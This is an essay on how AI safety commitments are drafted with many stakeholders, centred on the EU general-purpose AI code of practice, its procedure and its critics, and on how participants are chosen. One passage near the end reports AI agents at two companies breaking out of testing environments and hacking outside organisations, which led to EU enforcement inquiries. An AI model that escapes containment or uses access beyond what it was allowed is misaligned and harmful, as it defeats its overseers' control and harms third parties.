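# How to draft AI safety commitments with many stakeholders

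## What AI safety commitments are and what real deliberation would mean

An AI safety commitment is a written promise by AI developers to take stated steps to reduce risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Some are voluntary and some are tied to a law. Governments have collected them from the largest developers since 2023, and the European Union has invited outsiders to help write one. When companies, civil society groups, academics and governments all take part in the drafting, it is called a multistakeholder process. The hope is that participants will bring facts and objections that the drafters lack. Whether these help depends on how the drafters respond to them, and drafters' duties vary widely with the kind of document.

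### Three kinds of document

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at an AI safety summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. The archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risk becomes intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies keep some discretion, since they may withhold sensitive commercial information and their approaches "may evolve" so long as they explain the changes in public.

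It is not entirely clear who wrote the Seoul pledge. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), British officials said the UK and Korean governments had secured it. The Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, credited the companies with establishing it "in collaboration with" the governments. By Lee's account, the companies wrote much of the pledge themselves. The announcement includes about two dozen supportive statements but doesn't mention any rejected proposals.

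Nothing happens to a company that breaks such a pledge, beyond embarrassment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) put the number of signatories without a published framework at eight out of twenty, including all three Chinese ones. That fits the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), where METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. The voluntary commitments that the White House collected from sixteen companies in 2023 and 2024 had a similarly mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave an average score of 74.4% to the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and 40.7% to the other ten. (The six are also among the largest developers, so the gap is weak evidence that the association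 itself helped.)

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise it made alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) argued that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards by itself. It moved part of its plans into "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. Whether or not those reasons were good, nobody outside the company had a right to an answer before the text changed.

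The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding legal duties. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places these duties on their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

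Independent experts, selected by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote several drafts of the EU code with comments from hundreds of participants. Those participants' role has a weak legal basis. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office "may invite" providers to take part, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The wording of the EU AI Act's *Recital 116*, part of the preamble, is weaker still, since under it the AI Office "could, where appropriate" consult them. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so everyone negotiated knowing that officials could replace the text.

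California's Senate Bill 53 is a binding rule written by legislators, and a large frontier developer in its scope must write, publish and comply with a safety framework whether or not it likes the law's wording. But GovAI traces that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to voluntary frameworks that companies had first written for themselves, so whoever drafts a voluntary pledge may be writing the first version of a law.

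### Notice and comment, and why a voluntary code escapes it

Agencies, not legislatures, write many of the binding rules in the United States, and the law regulates how they must treat outsiders when drafting them. Under a procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes the proposed text and asks the public for comments, as the government's guide, the *Reg Map*, describes. It must then consider the comments and explain the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. Courts do not always require a detailed response. In a 2003 case described in *Developments in Administrative Law and Regulatory Practice*, challengers complained that the Environmental Protection Agency had given only a "general and generic" response to comments on a drinking-water standard, and the judges quickly dismissed the complaint. The duty to consider comments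 also starts late. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* points out that rulemaking begins long before the notice appears, when an agency first considers whether to act.

A voluntary code falls outside this duty because it is a statement by the companies that sign it. The statute defines a rule as an "agency statement" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, as quoted in *Strengthening the Informational and Notice-Giving Functions of the Federal Register* (1976) by ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Even where an agency writes the text, the law exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy. Half a century ago, ACUS recommended that agencies invite comments on such guidance after issuing it, and publish a response to the significant ones within 60 days of the close of comments. The recommendation was only advice to agencies and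 did not cover companies.

The EU code falls under Article 56 rather than American procedure. Under that article, the AI Office must aim for a code that takes "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", but nobody has a duty to reply to those parties. The drafters could leave every objection unanswered without breaching it.

### Capture, noise and the deadline

Two things commonly go wrong when drafters let outsiders in, and they pull in opposite directions.

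Capture means that a process serves the firms it is meant to bind because they have better access, better information or more bargaining power. It can happen without bribery or bad faith. During the drafting of the EU code, the AI Office held separate workshops for model providers. The chairs could base their questions on what the providers had already submitted, and the meetings ran under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Other participants received high-level minutes, according to the European Commission. Some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving US technology companies privileged access. The workshops alone do not prove the charge, and there is a decent case for holding them, since providers know things about their models that nobody else does and may not disclose them in front of competitors. But the workshops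 show how capture could happen, because providers could make their case to the drafters with no opponents present.

Noise means submissions that take up drafters' time without adding a reason, a fact or a reliable sign of what people want. In the best-known case, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Sincere submissions can also be noise. If 5,000 people each paste in the same paragraph, the drafters learn something useful, that 5,000 people cared enough to send it, but they have only one argument to consider.

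Opening the process to more people is the obvious way to prevent capture, but it adds noise. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary for the EU code. If each had sent one submission that took half an hour to read, reading them all would have taken one person 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Drafters facing that many submissions will tend to look for the ones they already know to be competent, often those from large firms with legal departments, so openness can also lead to capture. Restricting entry by invitation, expertise or organisation size reduces noise, but it hands the process to people who already have access to the drafters. Chatham House wanted the AI Office to report publicly on how to stop an inclusive consultation becoming over-crowded and which meetings to keep closed.

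I would not call the two problems perfectly opposed, and neither would most people who run consultations.

Drafters need time to sort submissions and to check an insider's claim that some measure is technically impossible, and they will probably do less of both when a deadline is close. The European Commission (2024) planned to finish the EU's AI code of practice by April 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force, and the Act itself required it by 2 May. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) note in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the drafters missed that date. Short rounds also favour participants who can assign paid staff to a 100-page draft within days, and some observers of the EU process said its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers to entry. But without a deadline, anyone who prefers no code can prevent one by stalling.

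### A working definition and a test

Deliberation, unlike adding up preferences, is an exchange of reasons in which participants answer objections and may change the text in response. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) describes it as decision-making centred on talk instead of votes, in which participants justify their positions, listen, and are willing to revise their initial preferences. A survey of 10,000 people can be excellent evidence of opinion without involving any deliberation.

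Four questions make the definition usable for judging a drafting process:

1. Are reasons stated? Participants say why they want a change, and drafters say why they chose their wording.
2. Does each distinct objection get an answer? "Distinct" matters here. Ten thousand copies of one argument need one answer, and an argument that only one person made also needs one.
3. Can a reader trace changes to reasons? Someone who compares two drafts should be able to find out why a clause appeared or vanished, including when the reason came up in a private meeting.
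4. Can the losing sides see why they lost? John Stuart Mill wanted a parliament in which people whose view did not prevail could feel that others had heard it and had set it aside "for what are thought superior reasons".

The test measures whether reasons had a chance to influence the text, and a process can pass it without reaching agreement. Steenbergen and colleagues treat consensus as something to aim at, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus", which tolerates dissent once objections have been addressed. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a good text. Theorists disagree about whether deliberation leads to better outcomes, and drafters could answer every objection politely and still produce a code too weak to prevent anything. Notice and comment does reasonably well on the second question, at least for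 significant comments, but poorly on matters the agency settled before publishing its proposal.

### How researchers score deliberation

Political scientists' best-known measure of deliberation is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues based on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences. Coders go through a debate speech by speech, skip passages that make no demand (a proposal about what should or should not be done), and code the rest in seven categories.

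| Category | What the coder judges | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether the speaker could speak freely | 0 disruptive interruption; 1 normal |
| Level of justification | How fully reasons support the demand | 0 no reason; 1 a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 one complete argument; 3 two or more |
| Content of justification | Whose interests the speaker invokes | 0 a particular group; 1 neutral; 2a the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b the least advantaged |
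| Respect toward groups | Tone about the people a policy would help | 0 only negative; 1 implicit respect; 2 explicit respect |
| Respect toward demands | Tone about other speakers' proposals | 0 only negative; 1 implicit respect; 2 explicit respect |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Treatment of opposing arguments | 0 ignored; 1 mentioned but disparaged; 2 mentioned neutrally; 3 valued |
| Constructive politics | Willingness to seek compromise | 0 holds position; 1 compromise that belongs to another debate; 2 compromise on the matter at hand |

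Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Two of them separately coded 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Agreement was lowest, at 73%, on the level of justification, the category closest to the quality of argument. Every speech scored 0 for constructive politics because nobody moved from their opening position.

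In one exchange from that debate, a Conservative member asked whether the position of women had not improved over the previous twenty years. The Labour speaker, Jane Griffiths, replied that she saw no reason for complacency. The paper uses her reply as an example of ignoring a counterargument, because it does not address whether women's position had improved. A drafter replying to comments does the same thing by thanking a commenter for raising an important issue without addressing what they said.

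The index works fairly well for drafting on the first two questions of the test. Coders could treat each requested amendment as a demand, score its justification, and then score the drafters' reply as they would a speaker's treatment of a counterargument. The index can't show whether a change in the text follows from a reason, because it measures what people say and not what happens afterwards. To find that out, a researcher needs the successive drafts and a record of replies.

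The index also leaves out sincerity, since coders cannot observe it, so a lobbyist can score highly with a well-built argument that he does not believe. It does not check whether reasons are true. Its measure of participation covers only people who are already in the room, which Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge is a serious limit outside parliaments. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has produced no threshold for high or low quality, so researchers can use scores to rank debates but not to judge whether any of them is good enough.

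*"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* uses as its "best-practice" parliamentary case a Swiss committee that discussed a constitutional article on languages behind closed doors in the 1990s, which suggests that good deliberation does not have to be public. But the closed doors shouldn't get all the credit. The committee also worked in a political system built on consensus, on a subject that did not divide people sharply, and its members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. AI safety rules have few of those advantages. A closed committee can also score well on every speech and still fail the fourth question if the people outside never learn why they lost.

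## How the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The AI Office originally planned to write the code behind closed doors, much as the Swiss committee had worked. After criticism, it consulted nearly 1,000 stakeholders, a change that the legal scholar Martin Ebers describes as a swing "to the opposite extreme" in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

### From the call to the final text

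On 30 July 2024 the Office published a call for participants, and around the same time it opened a public consultation on what the code should contain. Anyone who wanted to help draft the code had to sign up by 25 August, less than four weeks later and during the summer holidays. The online plenary on 30 September was open only to eligible people who had signed up. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), participants included model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, civil society groups and academics. Representatives of EU member states also followed the process, and public bodies from elsewhere in the world could attend as observers.

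The participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable or most widely used models could cause. Those three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance inside the company, respectively.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, rather than the participants themselves. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome, and to balance gender and geography. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who chaired the group on governance. The names and most of the submission counts below come from the opening statement to the European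 Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Stage | Published | Time for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 2024 | until September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 10 days or two weeks | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | no public count found |
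| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none | |

Accounts differ on how long the first window for written comments lasted. The European Commission's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives two weeks after a meeting. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry-side commentary, complained of only 10 days. If each submission came from a different participant, roughly a third of participants commented in writing on each of the first two drafts.

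The number of comments on the third draft is missing because the chairs reported each draft's count in the opening statement of the next, and there was no fourth draft. The European Commission's official page for the finished code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, doesn't give a figure either.

The AI Office had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February 2025, but it arrived three weeks late. The chairs wrote that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The process paused after criticism of that draft, and the drafters consulted providers again before finishing, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The final text came 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. It has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft, in three chapters on transparency, copyright,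 and safety and security. Ordinary participants saw no version between the third draft and the final one that they could comment on.

### How ordinary participants were heard

According to MediaLaws, working group members could give input in four ways: answering online polls during the video meetings, asking to speak, typing questions into an online form, or filling in a questionnaire about the draft. Speaking was the most limited of these, because the organisers allowed only ten preselected speakers per meeting, or roughly one in thirty members of a group of about 300.

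The January 2025 round had five meetings because the transparency and copyright group met once on each subject. If the November and March rounds also had five, there were about 150 turns to speak in the entire process. Having so few was probably unavoidable with 1,000 participants, since giving everyone in a group of 300 two minutes would have taken ten hours.

The polls reached more people, but they could only measure opinion on questions the chairs thought to ask. Anyone who thought the chairs had framed the problem wrongly had to get a speaking slot or object in writing. The chairs took questions in the meetings, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), so there was some live exchange of reasons. Only the written survey let every participant make a full argument, and whether that counted as deliberation depended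 on the response they received.

Model providers could use all of these channels and also had workshops of their own with the chairs.

### What came back to participants

The drafters published minutes of the provider workshops and, at the plenary, gave participants a summary of the working group meetings. The third draft came with two FAQs, an explainer, and a drafting plan that set out the chairs' principles and assumptions. The result is mixed when we apply the four questions from the previous section to this material.

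The drafters gave general reasons for their choices. They wrote that measures should be stricter where the risk is higher or less certain, and that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. They also stated their assumption that only a few providers would face the systemic-risk rules, so outsiders could check it. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) compares the drafters' expectation of 5 to 15 providers with the roughly 33 models that exceeded the Act's threshold for training compute. One provider can have several models, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But such general reasons rarely explain why a particular clause is worded as it is.

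The process did badly on the second question, whether each distinct objection got an answer. The chairs told participants that their feedback had been "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes", but didn't match comments to changes. The drafts came without a public list of objections and answers. An FAQ can deal with common misunderstandings, but someone who submitted a specific argument can't learn from it whether anyone found a flaw in that argument.

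The third question is whether a reader can trace changes to reasons, and the treatment of key performance indicators shows why this is difficult. These indicators are measurable targets for judging whether a company is keeping its commitments, and Article 56 of the AI Act asks for them "as appropriate". The second draft included preliminary examples. In the third, the chairs announced that they had removed the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect any in the final text. Readers could see what had replaced them, but not which objections had persuaded the chairs.

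The Commission gave an explanation of sorts in its assessment of 1 August 2025. It found the omission acceptable because implementation was at an early stage and the companies' capacities varied, and it encouraged the companies to consider developing indicators in future. Participants might have had good answers to that argument in March, but by August the text was final.

Other changes are even harder to trace. Earlier drafts had provisions to protect whistleblowers, but Soder and Prović point out that the final text refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably would not cover employees in the United States. Some critics attribute the late changes to lobbying.

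When the code came out, people on several sides were still asking why they had lost. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the technology trade association CCIA Europe still found the code too prescriptive and thought it went beyond the AI Act. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, complained that last-minute changes had removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment. They asked how this respected due process when Parliament had not been consulted. Benifei still urged providers to sign, because they had already won important concessions. Complaints from both sides don't show that a code is balanced, as drafters often assume, because they could equally mean that the drafters didn't explain their decisions to either side.

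The Commission's assessment did not discuss any of this. It concluded that the code took due account of everyone's interests, as Article 56 requires. The reasons MediaLaws lists from that assessment all concern the code's content, for instance that documentation duties are proportionate to a provider's size and that the copyright measures weigh feasibility against the protection of rightsholders. On that reading, a code could meet the requirement even if its drafters had read none of the submissions.

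### Was the procedure lawful?

Ebers made the main legal case against the procedure in April 2025, while the third draft was under discussion. He compared the code to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to fill in the details of EU laws. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the European Court of Justice has treated them as "part of EU law" that must be made in accordance with the rule of law. Ebers argued that the same requirement should apply to the code because it would have a similar effect once the Commission approved it. But only Article 56 governed how the code was drafted, whereas a dedicated EU regulation governs how standards bodies work.

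Ebers also argued that the draft added to the Act by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to get external assessments before release. The Act requires only adversarial testing. The Commission may approve a code through an implementing act, which is a measure for carrying out a law and cannot amend or supplement it. He took no position on whether external assessment was a good idea.

Some of his criticisms have held up better than others. That August, the Commission confirmed the code through an opinion on its adequacy. Article 56 treats this separately from approval by implementing act, the step he most feared. The third draft's preamble also stated that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. And he overstated his case when he wrote that the drafting lacked input from Parliament and oversight from member states. Before the second draft, the chairs had presented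 their work to national experts, a parliamentary working group, and the AI Board, where the member states sit. But these were briefings, and none of these bodies had to consent to the text.

Ebers's complaint about missing rules is stronger. Article 56 imposes no duty to reply and does not set how long a comment window must last or who may speak. The chairs may have behaved well throughout, and Ebers did not question their willingness to consider different views, but a participant who felt ignored had no procedural rule to invoke.

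Soder and Prović defend the process by comparing it with standards bodies, which can take years, usually allow little public input, and may charge participation fees that keep smaller groups out. They argue that having independent experts mediate between many kinds of participants could be both more accessible and more legitimate. They also see a risk of tokenism, where people are included only for show, and their praise depends on the model being "genuinely implemented". They make a good case for including people but say less about what the drafters owed participants afterwards.

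Industry critics objected instead that the openness itself was unfair. The Disruptive Competition Project calculated that model developers made up only 4% of participants, although they know the technology best and would have to apply the code. Their small share matters less than it would in a majority vote, because participants did not vote on the text and the developers had private meetings with its drafters.

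### Who signed, and what happened next

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Meta had already refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so like Meta it has not signed the chapters on transparency and copyright. By September 2026 the Commission's official list had 21 full signatories plus xAI, fewer than it first announced. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on it.

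The Commission promised signatories to the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

After the code was published, its signatories formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. The taskforce first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*), and its work includes coordinating on guidance. Guidance often determines what a vague commitment requires in practice, so some of the drafting in effect continues in the taskforce, without the civil society groups and academics who commented on the text.

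The Code leaves much open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. Published answers to comments would have provided another obvious source, a record of why the drafters chose their wording.

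For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce anything. It held technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes as its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to demand information and access to models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced tools for complaints and whistleblowing.

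The first serious test of the code involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026 AI agents at the two companies broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

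It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape while still in testing, and the Act does exempt research. The code looks broader. The third draft committed signatories to start assessing and mitigating systemic risk during development, and Soder and Prović describe the final text as covering development too. So the Commission may still have to face a version of Ebers's objection in an enforcement case, over whether it can punish a company for breaking a commitment that goes further than the Act.

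The AI Office also had limited capacity, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully. Their letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

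### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The AI Office used a similar method for its second AI code, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. It opened a consultation on 4 September 2025 and accepted applications to take part until 9 October. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, again appointed by the Office, wrote the text.

For the later code on AI-generated content, the organisers set up two working groups instead of four and divided them by who has to comply. One covered companies that provide generative AI systems and must make their output detectable, and the other covered organisations that use such systems and must label what they publish. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) lists AI providers, makers of detection tools, civil society groups and academics in the same opening workshops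 in November 2025, whereas the workshops for the general-purpose code were for providers. In a mixed session, a company that calls a measure unworkable must do so in front of people who may know otherwise.

The labelling code was also drafted more slowly. Its two drafts came out about three months apart, in December 2025 and March 2026, while the first two drafts of the general-purpose code came out five weeks apart. The Commission published the final labelling code on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). That left companies 53 days before the duties applied, more than twice as long as signatories of the general-purpose code had.

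The chairs still introduced each draft with their own statement, as they did in the European Commission's March version (2026). Such a statement does not replace answers to individual objections.

About 190 organisations, including Meta, have signed, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The procedure deserves little of the credit for that. Labelling a deepfake is cheaper and less contentious than submitting a frontier model to a risk assessment, and many more organisations had a reason to sign because the code is open to those that merely use AI, such as Lufthansa and Getty Images.

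## Choosing who takes part

The AI Office let any eligible person sign up to help draft the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The participants were a mix of companies, civil society groups and academics, and only about 4% were model developers. The office could instead have allotted seats to industry, civil society, academia and government, or drawn names by lot from the whole population. The entry rule matters because drafters can only weigh objections that somebody raises.

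### An open door

Open consultations mostly attract organised groups and the people they mobilise. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025), who work at the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, examined all 88,925 comments on five US energy and climate rules. They had found in earlier work on the same rules that individuals sent 98% of the comments. Most of those individuals had copied a form letter from an organised campaign, and the letters came from fewer than ten templates. Nearly all the letters were about climate change in general and included little about the details of the rule.

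The other 2%, about 1,800 submissions, came from organisations and contained most of the technical argument. Two gas industry associations together filed 43 pages on a single policy. Many of these organisations also raised every point they might want to use in a later lawsuit, a tactic that Holm and Goodwin call "packing the record".

Holm and Goodwin measured technical argument by searching for keywords, which doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. They also picked the five rules for variety, so the percentages may not hold for other subjects. I still expect something similar with AI. People can't comment on a US rule unless they know about it, and few read the Federal Register, where agencies publish their proposals. The EU code's short summer sign-up window also made it harder to take part.

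Individuals know things that organisations don't. In a comment that was otherwise a form letter, one man told the Department of Transportation that he had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, and that drivers' behaviour since the pandemic was making it harder. According to Holm and Goodwin, agencies have little incentive to look for personal additions like his, because judges generally fault them only for ignoring technical arguments or the balance between competing interests.

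If anyone can take part, the organiser can't easily stop the same interest from being represented several times. A company can send its own staff, its trade association and a think tank that it funds. Campaigners can submit many copies of a form letter, and some people file under false names. Recruitment costs almost nothing, but staff must later spend time sorting the submissions, and participants give their own time unless an employer pays for it. These problems are tolerable if the drafters only want reasons, but the drafters can't use the number of comments to measure what the public wants.

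### Seats for each category

A group with allotted seats is small enough to negotiate. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The Trump administration criticised the law, and others blamed it for driving away technology companies. A policy working group, whose members included the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, met to work out a replacement and in March 2026 announced unanimous support for one, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, appreciated the group's work but said "the devil's in the details". He wanted to be sure consumers would have access to decisions about them and a chance to correct them (Birkeland, 2026).

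A group may agree unanimously because the people most likely to object were not given seats, so people can game a unanimity rule by influencing who gets one. Suppose an organiser gives five seats each to industry, civil society, academia and government. Industry then has 5 of 20 seats, or 25%. If the organiser instead counts model developers, business users of AI and start-ups as separate categories, industry has 15 of 30 seats, or half, and the organiser can still claim to treat every category equally. A nonprofit that depends on donations from AI companies can also sit as civil society, which is a good reason to make members declare their funding.

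The problem is worse when a company chooses whom to consult about its own commitments. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with the practices of 130 AI practitioners. The guidance recommended involving outsiders to rebalance power, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny. The practitioners mostly involved people for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. Most of the practitioners came from a paid survey platform, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures. A company that follows the usual practice will probably consult its customers rather than the people its models might harm.

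### Paying small organisations to take part

An organization that is offered a seat needs a lot of staff time to fill it for nine months. A large developer can give the work to its existing policy team. A consumer group with four staff has to take someone off other work, and may end up sending nobody.

European standards bodies have faced this problem for much longer than the AI Office. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) says that their private but nearly binding documents cause mistrust among academics and other parts of civil society. She argues that small firms, researchers and civil society should take part directly alongside industry. Ho-Dac volunteers on the French standards commission on AI, which is easier for a law professor with a university salary than for a small charity.

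The EU pays for some groups to take part in standards work. Its 2012 regulation on standardisation lets the Commission fund European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. The money lets them attend and comment, but not vote. At CEN and CENELEC, which are writing standards for the AI Act, the national standards organisations vote. The European example shows that public funding of participation is workable, but gives much less evidence about whether it changes the text. Funding might make more difference in a code of practice, where argument counts for more because nobody votes.

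Paying small organisations to take part would be fairly cheap. As a rough guess, €30,000 would cover half a year of one person's time, so 20 such grants would cost €600,000. Recipients might hesitate to criticise whoever pays them. An organiser can reduce that risk by using public money, paying a fixed sum whatever position the group takes, and publishing the list of recipients.

### Drawing names by lot

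A randomly selected panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about a subject and then discuss it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers wrote to all of them, asking each person to fill in a short survey about AI and say whether they would spend four days on the panel. They grouped the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position and set targets for each group, based partly on population statistics. Then they drew names, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel as close as possible to all the targets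 at once. When somebody dropped out, they drew a replacement the same way.

| | Answered the survey | Volunteered for four days | Sat on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Placed themselves on the political right (8–10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated than the people who only answered the survey, and fewer of them were on the political right. The weighted draw partly corrected for this, but an organiser can only correct for characteristics that the survey asks about. About one in 40 people invited volunteered, and someone willing to spend two weekends on AI is probably more interested in it than most people. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little.

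Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion. Even with a perfect draw, a 50–50 split in the population could show up as 35–65 on the panel. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would have no member in about one in eight simple random draws. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes an EU-funded project that aims to make assemblies pay more attention to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, which is hard to do with 40 seats. Global representation is harder still. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, reached 1,103 people in 69 countries in one round of its Global Dialogues, an average of 16 per country. The organisers warn against reading the results as a nationally representative poll.

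On the first day in Lausanne, panel members agreed on rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they heard more from experts and sorted their own concerns into eight clusters. They reduced these to five issues on the third day. On the last day, small groups wrote proposals, and the full panel debated them and voted where necessary. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while everyone watched.

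The published report gives all 20 proposals in the wording the members approved, but not their arguments for choosing these issues over others. The members asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No proposal deals with testing models before release, even though 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members set their own agenda, so drafters who want a panel's view on a particular commitment need to ask for it.

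A deliberative poll, the method used by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, produces statistics, not a joint text. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing, alternate between small groups and question sessions with experts, and then retake the survey. A control group takes both surveys without attending.

### Panels and AI

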